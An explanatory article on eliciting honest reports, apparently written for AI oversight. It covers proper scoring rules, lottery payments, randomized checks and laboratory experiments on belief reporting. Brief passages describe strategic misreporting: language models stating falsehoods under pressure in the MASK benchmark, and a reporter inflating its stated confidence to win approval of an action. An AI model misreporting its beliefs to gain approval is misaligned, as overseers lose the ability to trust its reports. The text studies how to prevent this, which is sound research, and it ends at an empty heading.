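# When honest reports from AI systems require randomized rewards or checks

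## What does it mean for honesty to need randomness?

Information elicitation is the study of how to get honest information from someone who may have reasons to distort it. Frongillo and Waggoner, in *Recent Trends in Information Elicitation*, define it as "the design of incentives for strategic agents to provide information". Its main tools came from weather forecasting in the 1950s. Economists then used them in experiments on belief, and researchers now apply them to AI systems.

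Theorems in the field show that, in several settings, a rule that includes a lottery or a coin toss can make honesty the best policy, while no rule with predictable consequences can. This is surprising, because one would expect a predictable reward for the truth to work at least as well as a gamble.

Each theorem involves an overseer and a reporter, who may be a person or an AI system. The overseer asks for a report and sets the reward, the check and the decision that follow from it. The overseer cannot see what the reporter believes, and usually cannot see what the reporter wants either. It can only attach consequences to the answer, announce them beforehand and keep to them. Under a fixed rule, those consequences depend only on the report and the observed outcome, while under a randomized rule they also depend on a chance draw by the overseer.

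AI oversight fits this description well. *The Endogeneity of Miscalibration* (Lovén and Tarkoma, 2026) considers a model that states how confident it is that an action will succeed. A scoring rule rewards the model for accuracy once the outcome is known, and an approval rule uses the same number to decide whether to allow the action. *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control* (Bergemann, Koh and Morris, 2026) studies a designer who knows neither the preferences nor the capabilities of an AI agent and commits to rewards that depend on its reports. The paper offers two readings of "preferences". On the literal reading, training has left the system with something that it optimizes for. On the looser reading, which is all the mathematics needs, the system's choices are coherent enough that an observer can describe them as if it were maximizing some quantity.

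### Honest reports and true reports

An honest report matches what the reporter believes, whether or not the belief is true. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an AI weather reporter that receives measurements of temperature, rainfall and wind, and is asked whether the sun was shining. Nobody measured sunshine, so the system has to infer it. Its answer is truthful if it matches the actual weather, and honest if it gives the value the system considers most probable. With poor instruments, the system will sometimes fail to be truthful, but it can always be honest. *Truthful AI* (2021) made the same distinction earlier, saying that even a good "truthful" system will occasionally state a falsehood, while a fully honest one may be possible.

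Accuracy and honesty also diverge when measured. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) first put language models under pressure to state something false, then asked them about the same fact in neutral terms to find out what they believed. It measured accuracy by comparing the belief with the facts, and honesty by comparing the statement with the belief. Across 27 models, more training compute was associated with higher accuracy (a rank correlation of 0.87) and lower honesty (−0.60). Those models date from early 2025 or before, so the figures describe a past generation. A weakness of the method is that it infers a model's beliefs from the answers it gives consistently when not under pressure, and those answers are themselves reports.

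Saying only what one believes is a narrow notion of honesty. Nejati-Mehr, Friedl and Ward (2026), in *Honesty and Its Limits*, discuss an older example in which John asks his new girlfriend Mary whether she has seen her ex-boyfriend Valentino this week. Mary replies that Valentino has been sick with mononucleosis for two weeks. This is true, but she also had a date with him the night before. Mary believes everything she says, yet she is plainly being dishonest. Nejati-Mehr and colleagues conclude that honesty means giving the other person good reason for trust, which can require volunteering information. The theorems on elicitation mostly avoid this difficulty because the overseer frames the question and the reporter only fills in a blank, often with a single probability. This prevents evasions like Mary's, but it doesn't help with questions the overseer failed to ask.

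### Expected value, utility and risk

The expected value of a gamble is the average of its possible payments, each weighted by its probability. A ticket with a 50% chance of 20,000 ducats and a 50% chance of nothing has an expected value of 10,000 ducats. Daniel Bernoulli argued in 1738 that it would be sensible for a rich man to pay 9,000 ducats for that ticket, but not for a pauper. The first several thousand ducats would transform the pauper's life, while the next several thousand would add less.

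A utility function records how much someone values each amount or outcome, and expected utility is the probability-weighted average of those values. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* gives the example of choosing whether to carry an umbrella when the chance of rain is 0.6. Being dry but encumbered is worth 5, being wet is worth 0, and being dry and unencumbered is worth 10. Taking the umbrella yields 5 for certain, while leaving it yields 0.4 × 10 = 4 on average, so taking it is the better choice. If the three values were instead 4, 2 and 8, their order would be the same, but leaving the umbrella would be better, with an expected utility of 4.4 rather than 4. To predict what a reporter will do under uncertainty, an overseer therefore needs to know how far apart the reporter's values for the outcomes are, as well as their order.

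When the outcomes are amounts of money or reward, the shape of the utility function expresses the reporter's attitude to risk. If each further unit adds less utility than the one before, the curve bends downward and the reporter is risk-averse, preferring a sure amount to a gamble with the same expected value. If each unit adds more, the reporter is risk-seeking. If each adds the same amount, the function is a straight line and the reporter is risk-neutral. Maximizing expected value and maximizing expected utility always lead to the same choice only in this last case. Not everyone accepts this way of describing risk. *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022), a Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on rivals to expected utility, describes a miser who likes each dollar exactly as much as the last and still dislikes gambling. Such a person can respond to lotteries in ways that violate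 expected utility theory, so proofs that assume the theory do not cover every possible reporter.

### Scoring a probability

Suppose the overseer wants to know how likely an event is. The reporter states a probability r, and later everyone sees whether the event happened. Let x be 1 if it did and 0 if it did not. A scoring rule is a formula that turns r and x into a reward. According to Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, the meteorologist Glenn Brier was the first, in 1950, to look for a score that a dishonest forecaster could not "play". His answer was the squared error, (r − x)², which the forecaster tries to keep small. Subtracting it from 1 gives an equivalent reward for the forecaster to maximize:

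score = 1 − (r − x)²

Take a reporter who believes that the event has probability 0.8. With probability 0.8 the score will be 1 − (1 − r)², and with probability 0.2 it will be 1 − r². The expected score is

0.8 × [1 − (1 − r)²] + 0.2 × [1 − r²] = 0.84 − (r − 0.8)².

The squared term is never negative and is zero only at r = 0.8. The honest report therefore scores 0.84 on average, compared with 0.83 for a report of 0.9, 0.80 for an overconfident 1 and 0.75 for a noncommittal 0.5. For any belief p, the expected score is 1 − p(1 − p) − (r − p)², which is highest at r = p.

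Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, call a rule proper if no other report has a higher expected score than the honest one, and strictly proper if every other report has a lower one. A flat fee that ignores the report is proper, since lying gains nothing, but it gives the reporter no reason to be honest. Some plausible formulas are not even proper. If the squared error is replaced with the plain distance between r and x, the expected score at a belief of 0.8 becomes 0.2 + 0.6r, which is highest at r = 1, so the reporter does best by claiming certainty.

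Frongillo and Waggoner point out that scoring rules are the same mathematical object as loss functions, the penalties that machine learning models are trained to reduce. For example, developers who train a model to minimize squared error on yes-or-no outcomes are applying Brier's rule.

The calculation assumes two things. The overseer must eventually find out x, which is impossible for some questions, such as the unmeasured sunshine. The reporter must also care about the expected score itself. A report of 0.8 scores 0.96 if the event happens and only 0.36 if it does not, while a report of 0.5 scores 0.75 either way. A risk-averse reporter will accept a lower average score to narrow that gap, so it will move its report toward 0.5. Multiplying every reward by ten preserves strict properness, but applying a curved utility function to the rewards does not.

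### Where chance can enter

The overseer can add a chance draw at four points.

One option is to randomize the size of the reward. Instead of paying 36 cents for a score of 0.36, the overseer can give the reporter a 36% chance of winning one dollar. Schlag and van der Weele (2013) describe the method in *Eliciting Probabilities, Means, Medians, Variances and Covariances without Assuming Risk Neutrality*. The overseer draws a number at random from the range of possible scores and pays the prize if the number does not exceed the reporter's score. The reporter can then receive only the full prize or nothing, so the shape of its utility curve between those two payments no longer matters.

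The overseer's decision based on the report can also give the reporter a reason to lie. Suppose the overseer approves an action whenever the reported chance of success is at least 0.7, and approval is worth 0.04 to the reporter on the same scale as the quadratic score. A reporter who believes the chance is 0.6 loses (0.7 − 0.6)² = 0.01 in expected score by claiming 0.7 but gains 0.04 from approval, so it will lie. Lovén and Tarkoma describe such a report as "paid for twice", once for accuracy and once for what it authorizes. They credit Yiling Chen and colleagues with showing that the decision rules that leave a proper score proper are the completely mixed ones, which give every available action some chance of being chosen. This property is called full support.

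The overseer can also choose at random which reports to check. If it has time to check only five out of a hundred, this can keep the reporter from knowing which five.

Finally, the overseer can randomize which question it pays for. It might ask twenty questions, collect all the answers, and only then draw the one to pay for. If it paid for all twenty, a risk-averse reporter could distort one answer to insure against bad luck on another. Paying for only one removes that incentive because there is no second payment to insure. The reporter would still shade its answer to each question toward 0.5, however, so the overseer may need a lottery within each question as well.

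These devices share much of their mathematics. *General Truthfulness Characterizations Via Convex Analysis* (Frongillo and Kash, 2012) treats scoring rules, auctions and decision rules as cases of one model. The reporter has some private information t and reports t′, and its score A(t′, t) depends on both. The rule is truthful if A(t′, t) is never larger than A(t, t). The model's main requirement is that, for any given report, the score must be a straight-line function of the true t. The quadratic score meets this requirement because the expected score for a report r is 1 − r² + (2r − 1)p, a straight line in the belief p. Each possible report gives the reporter a different line, and the honest report gives the line that is highest at the reporter's actual belief.

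This requirement helps explain the appeal of lotteries. Under expected utility theory, doubling the chance of winning a prize doubles its contribution to expected utility, whatever the reporter's attitude to risk. Doubling an amount of money may not double its utility. With a lottery, the overseer can therefore predict how the reward's value to the reporter changes with the chance of winning, without knowing the reporter's tastes.

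### Three meanings of "necessary"

The claim that honesty needs randomness can mean three quite different things.

Needing randomness can mean that no fixed rule works at all, which we can call absolute necessity. Schlag and van der Weele prove that no fixed payment formula elicits a probability if the reporter's utility function could be anything. Their intuition is that the overseer has only one observed outcome to work with but two unknowns, the belief and the utility function.

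Honesty can need randomness in the sense that fixed rules work but cost more or deliver something worse. An overseer that checks all hundred reports doesn't need a random draw, but it pays for a hundred checks when five randomly chosen ones might have been enough. Randomness is economically necessary here, so the case for it depends on the price of checking and disappears if checking becomes cheap.

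It can also mean that a fixed rule works only if the overseer knows something it usually does not. If the overseer knew that the reporter values each amount at its square root, it could pay the square of the quadratic score. The reporter's square root would undo the squaring, so someone who believes 0.8 would again do best to report 0.8. Theo Offerman and colleagues, whom Schlag and van der Weele cite, do roughly this with people. They measure how far each person departs from risk neutrality and correct the reports accordingly. In such a case randomness is informationally necessary, meaning that the overseer could do without it if it knew enough about the reporter.

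The payment problem appears under two of these headings because the kind of necessity depends on what the overseer can learn. Randomness is absolutely necessary when the overseer faces an arbitrary and unknown utility function, but the necessity is informational when the overseer could measure the function first. Any claim that randomness is necessary depends on which reporters the rule has to handle and which facts the overseer may use, so a theorem that seems to be a serious obstacle under one set of assumptions can be harmless under another.

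Whether randomness is necessary also depends on what the overseer wants. In the approval example, the overseer could tolerate the lie and raise the approval threshold from 0.7 to 0.9. A reporter who believes 0.6 would then lose 0.09 by claiming 0.9, which is more than approval is worth, so it reports 0.6 and the overseer rejects it. A reporter who believes 0.75 would lose only 0.0225, so it claims 0.9 and the overseer approves it. The break-even belief is exactly 0.7, where the loss of 0.04 equals the value of approval. Lovén and Tarkoma prove that a suitably raised threshold sorts reporters perfectly under any strictly proper score, provided that approval is not worth too much to them. The rule uses no randomness and every approval is correct, but every reporter with a belief of at least 0.7 and below 0.9 misreports it. This rule is therefore enough for an overseer that only wants to approve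 the right reporters, but not for one that wants to know what they actually believe.

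## Why can no fixed payment elicit a probability when the attitude to risk is unknown?

Suppose the overseer pays the quadratic score, 1 − (r − x)², in dollars, and the report affects nothing else. A risk-averse reporter will still shade its answer toward 0.5, and we can calculate by how much if we know its utility function.

Take a reporter who believes that the event has probability 0.8 and values each amount of money at its square root. Its expected utility from a report r is

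0.8 × √(1 − (1 − r)²) + 0.2 × √(1 − r²).

An honest report of 0.8 gives an expected utility of 0.9038, while a report of 0.7 gives 0.9060. The reporter will choose r at about 0.74, which gives the maximum of 0.9070.

Changing the report from 0.7 to 0.8 raises the payment from 91 to 96 cents if the event happens and lowers it from 51 to 36 cents if it does not. The change is therefore a bet that wins 5 cents or loses 15. A risk-neutral reporter accepts this bet if its belief is 0.75 or more. The square-root reporter would lose the 15 cents when it has less money and each cent matters more to it, so it accepts only if its belief is above about 0.815. If its belief is 0.8, it prefers reporting 0.7 to reporting 0.8.

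Other attitudes to risk lead to other reports. *Eliciting Subjective Probabilities with Binary Lotteries* (Harrison, Martínez-Correa and Swarthout, 2012) gives the example of a somewhat less risk-averse reporter, who turns a belief of 0.7 into a report of 0.66 and a belief of 0.3 into 0.34. A risk-seeking reporter who believes 0.8 and values each amount at its square does best to claim certainty. The overseer sees only the report, so cannot tell whether 0.74 is the honest answer of a risk-neutral reporter or the shaded answer of someone who believes 0.8.

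### The theorem and its proof

No fixed payment formula elicits the probability of an event in the setting that Schlag and van der Weele study (their Proposition 1). The overseer may choose any formula but observes the outcome only once. The reporter maximizes expected utility, and all the overseer knows about the reporter's utility function u is that the reporter prefers some prize M to nothing. No fixed formula elicits the expected value of every uncertain quantity either. Such a formula would also elicit probabilities, because the probability of an event is the expected value of a quantity that equals 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not.

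For the proof, write g₁(r) for the payment if the event happens and g₀(r) for the payment if it does not. A reporter with belief p chooses r to maximize

p·u(g₁(r)) + (1 − p)·u(g₀(r)).

Risk-neutral reporters are among those the formula has to handle. Schlag and van der Weele first show that, to keep them honest at every belief, g₁ must rise as the report rises and g₀ must fall. A function that only rises or only falls has a well-defined slope at almost every point, so calculus applies. At the best report, a tiny change in r neither raises nor lowers expected utility. If the best report is the honest one, r = p, this means that

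p·u′(g₁(p))·g₁′(p) + (1 − p)·u′(g₀(p))·g₀′(p) = 0.

Here g₁′ and g₀′ are the rates at which the two payments change with the report, and u′ is the value to the reporter of a little more money at a given payment. Rearranging gives

u′(g₀(p)) / u′(g₁(p)) = −p·g₁′(p) / [(1 − p)·g₀′(p)].

The right side contains only the belief and the overseer's formula, so it is the same for every reporter who holds that belief. The left side depends on the reporter's attitude to risk. It is the value of an extra cent when the event doesn't happen, divided by its value when the event does. For a risk-neutral reporter, this ratio is always 1. For the square-root reporter at an honest report of 0.8, where the payments are 36 and 96 cents, it is about 1.63. No formula can make the right side equal both numbers.

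The ratio is 1 for everyone if the two payments are equal. This can happen at one report at most, because g₁ rises with the report while g₀ falls. With the quadratic score, it happens at 0.5.

The comparison between 0.7 and 0.8 shows the same problem without calculus. Each increase in the reported probability is a bet, and the payment formula fixes how much the reporter can win or lose. The reporter's attitude to risk then determines how confident it must be to take the bet. If the overseer adjusts the stakes so that one reporter answers honestly, a reporter with a different attitude to risk will have a reason to misreport.

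### Paying in chances instead of amounts

The overseer can escape the theorem with a lottery payment, which turns the score into a chance of winning the prize M. If the score g(r, x) always lies between a minimum A and a maximum B, that chance is (g(r, x) − A)/(B − A). Averaging over the outcomes the reporter considers possible, its expected utility is

u(0) + [u(M) − u(0)] × (E[g(r, x)] − A)/(B − A),

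where E[g(r, x)] is the expected score. The report can change only this last quantity. Since the reporter prefers the prize to nothing, u(M) − u(0) is positive, so the reporter maximizes its expected utility by maximizing its expected score. A strictly proper score then makes honesty the best policy whatever the shape of u. The calculation does assume that the reporter has no stake in the event beyond the payment.

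For the quadratic score, A is 0 and B is 1. A reporter who believes the probability is 0.8 and reports r has a 0.84 − (r − 0.8)² chance of winning. That chance is 84% for an honest report, 83.6% for a report of 0.74 and 80% for a report of 1. The square-root, risk-seeking and risk-neutral reporters all do best to report 0.8.

Schlag and van der Weele trace the idea of paying in chances of winning a prize to a 1961 article by Cedric Smith, who described it as adapted from Leonard Savage's 1954 book on the foundations of statistics. Savage credited Smith in 1971. Allen (1987), in *Discovering Personal Probabilities When Utility Functions are Unknown*, used lottery tickets to build scoring rules that do not require the overseer to know the expert's utility function. Harrison and colleagues name Allen's note and a 1990 article by Richard McKelvey and Talbot Page as apparently the first statements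 of the quadratic score paid in this way. Experiments are needed to test whether people respond to lottery payments as the algebra predicts.

### Choosing between a bet and a lottery

Another approach is to have the reporter make several choices and then carry out one of them at random. The best-known example is the mechanism that Gordon Becker, Morris DeGroot and Jacob Marschak published in 1964 to measure how much a person values something.

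Healy (2020), in *Explaining the BDM—or Any Random Binary Choice Elicitation Mechanism—to Subjects*, explains the mechanism with a cheeseburger. Each of 2,000 questions offers a choice between the cheeseburger and an amount of money, which rises from one cent to $20 in one-cent steps. Instead of answering each question, the person names the amount at which they would switch from the cheeseburger to the money. The experimenter then draws one question at random and hands over whatever the person chose there. If someone values the cheeseburger at $6 but claims $8, the false claim makes no difference on most questions. But if the $7 question is drawn, they get a cheeseburger when they would have preferred the $7. Understating the value can likewise leave them with money when they would have preferred the cheeseburger.

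An overseer could apply this to a ticket that pays $1 if an event happens. A risk-neutral reporter with a belief of 0.8 would value the ticket at 80 cents, and the overseer could read the probability off the price. The square-root reporter with the same belief would value it at only 64 cents, because the square root of 0.64 is 0.8. Its answer is honest, but the ticket's value to it depends on its attitude to risk as well as its belief. Schlag, Tremewan and van der Weele (2014), in *A Penny for Your Thoughts*, therefore derive a probability from the stated price only when the reporter is risk-neutral. So whether adding a random draw reveals the reporter's belief depends on what the draw decides.

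The mechanism that Edi Karni analyzed in 2009 fixes this by replacing the amounts of money on the list with chances of winning the same prize:

1. The reporter states a probability r.
2. The overseer draws a number q uniformly between 0 and 1.
3. If q is below r, the reporter gets a bet that pays the prize if the event happens.
4. If q is r or higher, the reporter gets a lottery that pays the same prize with chance q.

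Suppose the reporter believes the probability is 0.8 and considers saying 0.7. The change matters only for draws between 0.7 and 0.8, because with either report the reporter gets the bet for lower draws and the lottery for higher ones. If the draw is 0.75, saying 0.7 gets the reporter a lottery with a 0.75 chance of winning instead of a bet that it believes has a 0.8 chance. If it says 0.9 and the draw is 0.85, it keeps the bet when it could have had a lottery with a 0.85 chance.

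The overall chance of winning is

r·p + (1 − r²)/2 = 1/2 + p²/2 − (r − p)²/2.

The first term covers draws below r, which lead to the bet, and the second covers draws above r, which lead to the lottery. The final expression contains half the squared error from before, so Karni's mechanism is a quadratic score that rewards the reporter with a chance of winning and has half the penalty for misreporting. At a belief of 0.8, an honest report has an 82% chance of winning, while reports of 0.7 and 0.9 each have an 81.5% chance. Healy credits David Grether with the first use of this mechanism for beliefs, in 1981, and lists several researchers who later discovered it independently.

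### How general is the method?

*Eliciting beliefs by paying in chance* (Sandroni and Shmaya, 2013) states the principle behind both constructions. Any proper score with a lowest and a highest possible value can be rescaled to run from 0 to 1, then used as the chance of receiving the larger of two rewards. A score without both limits cannot be rescaled this way. The logarithmic score, for example, falls to minus infinity when an event that the reporter declared impossible happens. Schlag and colleagues note that cutting the score off at some minimum makes it no longer strictly proper.

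The principle requires less of the reporter than expected utility theory does. The reporter must hold beliefs that behave like probabilities, judge a gamble by the chances of its prizes, and prefer a higher chance of the larger prize. The miser described earlier can meet these conditions, and so can a reporter who gives too much weight to small chances and too little to large ones. Harrison and colleagues prove this for rank-dependent utility, a theory in which people distort probabilities before weighing outcomes. As long as the reporter still treats a higher chance as higher, the report that maximizes the undistorted chance of the larger prize also maximizes the distorted one.

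Someone who dislikes unknown odds might prefer a lottery with a stated 50% chance to a bet on either side of an unfamiliar question, and no single probability can explain both preferences. Healy suggests that the switching point still meaningfully measures how likely the event seems to such a person, but it is then unclear what number an honest report should contain.

Schlag and van der Weele extend the method beyond single probabilities. To elicit the expected value of a quantity, an overseer can score the report by its squared distance from the outcome. A different proper score elicits the median. Eliciting the variance, which measures how widely the possible values spread, requires two independent observations. The overseer can ask for a forecast of half the squared difference between them, because the expected value of that number is the variance. Paying in chances removes the problem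 of risk attitude, but the second observation is still necessary because even a risk-neutral reporter cannot be induced to reveal a variance with only one.

The overseer must also be able to observe whether the event happens. Healy knows of no strictly incentive-compatible way to elicit beliefs about events that nobody can check, and suspects that there is none. Sandroni and Shmaya apply lottery payments to a question with no checkable answer, whether Picasso was the best painter of the twentieth century. Their method, which comes from Drazen Prelec, asks several people for their own opinion and a forecast of how many others share it. The guarantee is weaker because honesty is only an equilibrium, meaning that nobody gains by lying if everyone else is honest, but honesty may not be best if others lie.

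Nicolas Lambert characterized all the scoring rules that induce honesty when preferences are unknown, and Sandroni and Shmaya note that their own construction is one of them. We can derive a basic test that any such rule must pass if the reporter could have any utility function that increases with money. For every amount t, no dishonest report can give a better chance of receiving more than t than the honest report does. If some lie gave a better chance of receiving more than 50 cents, a reporter who cared almost only about getting more than 50 cents would tell it.

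This test also shows how much a fixed rule can reveal. Under a fixed rule, the report and the outcome determine whether the payment exceeds t, so a report can make the payment exceed t always, never, only if the event happens, or only if it does not. If any report guarantees more than t, the honest report must guarantee it too, so whether the payment exceeds t reveals nothing about the belief. Otherwise the reporter chooses between a bet on the event and a bet against it, and switches from one to the other at a belief of exactly 0.5. So, leaving aside beliefs of exactly 0 or 1, a fixed rule that works for every attitude to risk can reveal only whether the reporter thinks the event more likely than not.

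### What fixed payments can still achieve

The overseer may only need to know which of two outcomes the reporter considers likelier. It can then offer a dollar for a correct prediction, and any reporter who prefers a dollar to nothing will predict the outcome it considers likelier. This also works with more than two outcomes. Schlag and colleagues point out that a fixed prize for naming the correct outcome reveals which one the reporter considers most likely, even if the reporter violates expected utility theory. For instance, if a system has to say which of five components caused a failure, the overseer can learn which one it considers most likely without a lottery, but not how confident it is.

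To learn more than this with a fixed rule, an overseer has to know something about the reporter's attitude to risk. If it knows the reporter's utility function, it can tailor the payment to it, as in the example of paying a square-root reporter the square of its score. *Tailored proper scoring rules elicit decision weights* (Carvalho, 2015) attributes this method to Robert Winkler's work in 1969 and shows that it fails when the reporter also distorts probabilities. Suppose a reporter believes 0.8 and distorts probabilities as Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman estimated from experiments. Even with a payment tailored perfectly to its utility function, it will report about 0.61 if the scores are gains and 0.74 if they are losses. Under a lottery payment, the result by Harrison and colleagues implies that the same reporter would say 0.8, provided it combines the uncertainty about the event and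 the lottery into one overall probability.

Tailoring the payment also gives the reporter a reason to misrepresent its attitude to risk. If the overseer believes the reporter values each amount at its square root, it will pay the square of the score, which is 41 cents for a score of 0.64. If it believes the reporter values each amount at its square, it will pay the square root of the score, which is 80 cents. A reporter that knows this will want to appear risk-seeking.

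The overseer can correct reports afterward, as Offerman and colleagues do, by first asking about events with known odds, such as rolls of dice. If someone consistently says 0.74 when the true chance is 0.8, the overseer can read a later 0.74 as a belief of 0.8, though the report itself is still inaccurate. The overseer could instead estimate the reporter's utility function and work backward to the belief, but that requires choosing a theory of decisions under risk. Andersen, Fountain and colleagues inferred significantly different beliefs from experimental choices depending on whether they assumed expected utility or rank-dependent utility.

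An overseer with only a rough idea of the reporter's tastes can still limit the error. Under the quadratic score, a risk-averse reporter's best answer satisfies

p/(1 − p) = r/(1 − r) × u′(g₀(r))/u′(g₁(r)).

The odds the reporter believes equal the odds it reports, multiplied by the relative value to it of an extra cent in the two outcomes. If the overseer is confident that the reporter is not risk-seeking, and that a cent is worth at most twice as much to it at the lowest payment as at the highest, then a report of 0.74 implies a belief between 0.74 and about 0.85. With Christopher Chambers and Nicolas Lambert, Healy has also studied how more general preferences affect reports under proper scores.

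The overseer can narrow this range by making the score a small part of what the reporter receives. If the overseer adds a fixed $100 to the payment, the square-root reporter with a belief of 0.8 will report 0.7995, which is close enough for many purposes. The reporter is nearly honest because the score now hardly changes how much an extra cent is worth to it. The theorem still holds, since some utility functions bend sharply even between $100 and $101, but an overseer who can rule those out doesn't need a lottery.

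Savage similarly defended the assumption of risk neutrality as tolerable when only moderate sums are at stake. But this argument works only if the reporter thinks of the $100 and the score as one total. People often seem not to, and Harrison and colleagues cite systematic evidence that experimental subjects behave as if they were risk-averse even over the relatively small sums paid in laboratories.

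## Do lottery payments make people report more honestly?

Under a lottery payment, anyone who wants the best chance of winning should report a probability honestly, whatever their attitude to risk. Economists usually test this by telling people the odds of an event, asking them for its probability and checking whether they report the same number. If participants believe the stated odds, the experimenter knows what an honest report would be.

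Hossain and Okui (2013) found in *The Binarized Scoring Rule* that predictions were closer to the true probability when the quadratic score set people's chance of a prize than when it set an amount of money. In the experiment, which their 2009 working paper *The Binarized Scoring Rule of Belief Elicitation* describes in detail, 153 students at Hokkaido University in Japan saw how many red, blue and black balls an urn contained and reported the chance of drawing a given color. After ten unpaid practice rounds, each student made one prediction under each form of payment. The average squared error was 106 with the lottery and 170 with money, which correspond to typical errors of about 10 and 13 percentage points. If the two payments worked equally well, a gap this large would arise by chance about 4% of the time.

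The pattern of errors also fits the theory. With money, the more risk-averse students shaded their reports further toward 50%, but with the lottery, attitude to risk had no detectable effect on reports. In a second experiment, 62 students in Hong Kong estimated a company's earnings from ten forecasts. The possible earnings were spread symmetrically, so even a risk-averse student did best by reporting the average under either payment. The two payments worked equally well. But lottery payments did not make people fully honest. For every 10-point rise in the true probability, the Hokkaido students' reports rose by 9.2 points with the lottery and 8.4 with money.

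Those students read the instructions for both payments together, which may have revealed what the researchers were comparing. Erkal, Gangadharan and Koh (2020), in *Replication*, therefore tested each payment on a separate group, using 120 students in Melbourne. When the true probability was not 50%, the 72 risk-averse students' reports were off by an average of 9 percentage points with the lottery and 15 with money. The type of payment made no significant difference among the other students. Even with the lottery, the risk-averse students' reports were on average 25 points away from 50%, while honest reports would have been 32.5 points away.

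Harrison and colleagues tested beliefs that people had to form for themselves. They spun a cage of 100 red and white balls in front of the participants, covered it, and asked how many balls were red. Each person answered once, for up to $50. The 70 people in the lottery group missed the true number by 12.8 on average, compared with 15.2 for the 68 in the money group. Some of this error reflects poor eyesight or guesswork, but the money group's answers were also closer to 50, as expected from risk-averse people.

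### Do people maximize their chance of winning?

In *Money does Not Induce Risk Neutral Behavior*, Selten, Sadrieh and Abbink (1995) tested the assumption behind lottery payments more directly by having people choose between gambles and put a value on them. One group played for money and another for lottery tickets. People who maximize their chance of winning should prefer whichever gamble yields the most tickets on average, so the ticket group should have looked risk-neutral, but it deviated from risk neutrality more than the money group did. The gap grew when participants could easily look up each gamble's average payoff, which should have made the best choice easier to find.

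Harrison, Martínez-Correa and Swarthout (2012), in *Inducing Risk Neutral Preferences with Binary Lotteries*, got a more favorable result with a simpler design. Their participants were generally risk-averse when playing for money, and lottery payments moved them significantly toward risk neutrality.

Oechssler and Sofianos (2019), in *The Binary Lottery Procedure does not induce risk neutrality*, then tried the method on 119 people in Heidelberg, using tokens that each gave a 1% chance of winning five euros. One task offered four gambles, including 38 tokens for certain and a coin toss between 72 and 16. A risk-neutral person would choose the coin toss, which had the highest average at 44 tokens, but only 34% of participants did. In another task, with ten choices, only 17% chose as a risk-neutral person would. These results were similar to those of earlier participants in the same laboratory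 who had played for money, so the lottery seems to have made people neither more nor less risk-neutral.

The results are worse for gambles than for beliefs, perhaps because someone choosing between gambles has no obvious honest answer to give. Someone who has to state a probability can answer honestly without thinking about the payment.

### When people learn how the payment works

In *Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility*, Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson (2022) examined what happens when people do think about the payment. Their participants, students in Pittsburgh, learned the odds that the experimenters had selected a red urn instead of a blue one, then reported those odds for a chance to win $8. The experimenters told everyone that their most accurate guess would give them the best chance of winning. One group also saw, for any report they considered, their exact chance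 of winning if the urn was red and if it was blue.

This extra information made people less honest. In the group that saw the numbers, 41.5% of reports differed from the stated odds, compared with 21.7% in the group that did not. Only 15% of the informed participants reported the odds correctly every time, compared with 50% of the uninformed. The informed group's false reports also leaned toward 50%. Another group started without the numbers but learned after each round how likely their reports had made them to win. Its rate of false reports rose from 21.7% in the first two rounds to 34.2% in the last two.

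A false report can look attractive even though it lowers the overall chance of winning. Suppose the chance of red is 80%. A participant who reports 70% lowers their chance of winning by 5 percentage points if the urn is red and raises it by 15 if it is blue. Because red is four times as likely as blue, the false report lowers the overall chance of winning from 84% to 83%.

Some participants got this wrong. One reported 50%, which guarantees a 75% chance of winning, and believed this would earn the most. Others seem to have hedged, accepting a slightly lower overall chance of winning to avoid a bad one if the unlikely urn came up. Someone who treats the two chances of winning as if they were amounts of money, and values each at its square root, will report about 0.74 when they believe 0.8, just as the square-root reporter does under a money payment. A lottery payment cannot stop someone from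 disliking a spread in the chances themselves. Danz and colleagues found that measured attitudes to risk did not predict who misreported, so ordinary risk aversion is probably not the explanation.

Danz and colleagues gave another group a calculator that combined the two chances into one. When the true odds were not 50%, false reports fell from 52.8% to 39.8%, and the lean toward 50% disappeared. But the rate was still almost double the 20.3% rate in the group that never saw the numbers.

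In a further test, 162 people chose directly among the pairs of chances, with no mention of beliefs. Most did not choose the pair with the best overall chance of winning, and they tended to prefer pairs in which the two chances were similar.

This distortion can change what researchers conclude. Danz and colleagues repeated a well-known experiment on gender and competition with 142 students. Without the numbers, men rated their chance of ranking first in their group 15 points higher than women who performed equally well did. With the numbers, the gap was 4 points and no longer statistically significant, because the men's reports had moved toward the center.

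These findings are compatible with the advantage that Hossain and Okui found for the lottery. Hossain and Okui compared the lottery with money, while Danz and colleagues compared people who knew the details with people who did not. When Danz and colleagues ran their test with the score paid in money, the details again increased false reports, from 25.6% to 39.2%. Sun (2022), in *Rethinking Incentive Compatibility*, found the same effect for the method in which people choose between a bet and a lottery, and attributed it to misunderstanding. An overseer can reveal something about the payment without increasing false reports this much. When Danz and colleagues described how the draw worked but gave no table of chances, 24.5% of reports were false, which is close to the rate with no details at all.

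### Why small lies are cheap

In the Pittsburgh experiment, a report that was 10 points off reduced the overall chance of winning the $8 prize by only one percentage point, which cost the participant 8 cents on average. A report that was 5 points off cost 2 cents, which may be too little to justify even brief thought.

One might hope to find a score that punishes small lies more heavily, but a short calculation shows that none can do so across the whole scale. Let g₁(r) be the chance of winning after a report r if the event happens, and g₀(r) the chance if it does not. Take two possible beliefs, p and a lower one r. Adding the cost of reporting r when one believes p to the cost of reporting p when one believes r gives

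(p − r) × {[g₁(p) − g₀(p)] − [g₁(r) − g₀(r)]}.

Dividing the scale from 0 to 1 into ten steps of 0.1 gives twenty possible lies between neighboring points, one in each direction for each step. The difference g₁ − g₀ stays between −1 and 1, so it can rise by at most 2 over the whole scale, and these costs add up to at most 0.1 × 2 = 0.2. A 10-point lie therefore costs at most 0.01 on average, or one percentage point. The quadratic score reaches this limit. Another score could make lies cost more in one part of the scale, but only by making them cost less elsewhere.

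The overseer can increase the expected loss from lying by offering a larger prize or asking a less precise question. Suppose it offers the prize for correctly predicting whether the event will happen. Someone who believes the probability is 0.55 has a 55% chance of winning with an honest prediction and a 45% chance with a dishonest one, a difference of 10 percentage points. Under the quadratic score, reporting 0.45 instead of 0.55 would lower the chance of winning by just one percentage point. Danz and colleagues suggest questions of this kind when researchers don't need an exact probability.

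### Is it better not to pay for accuracy?

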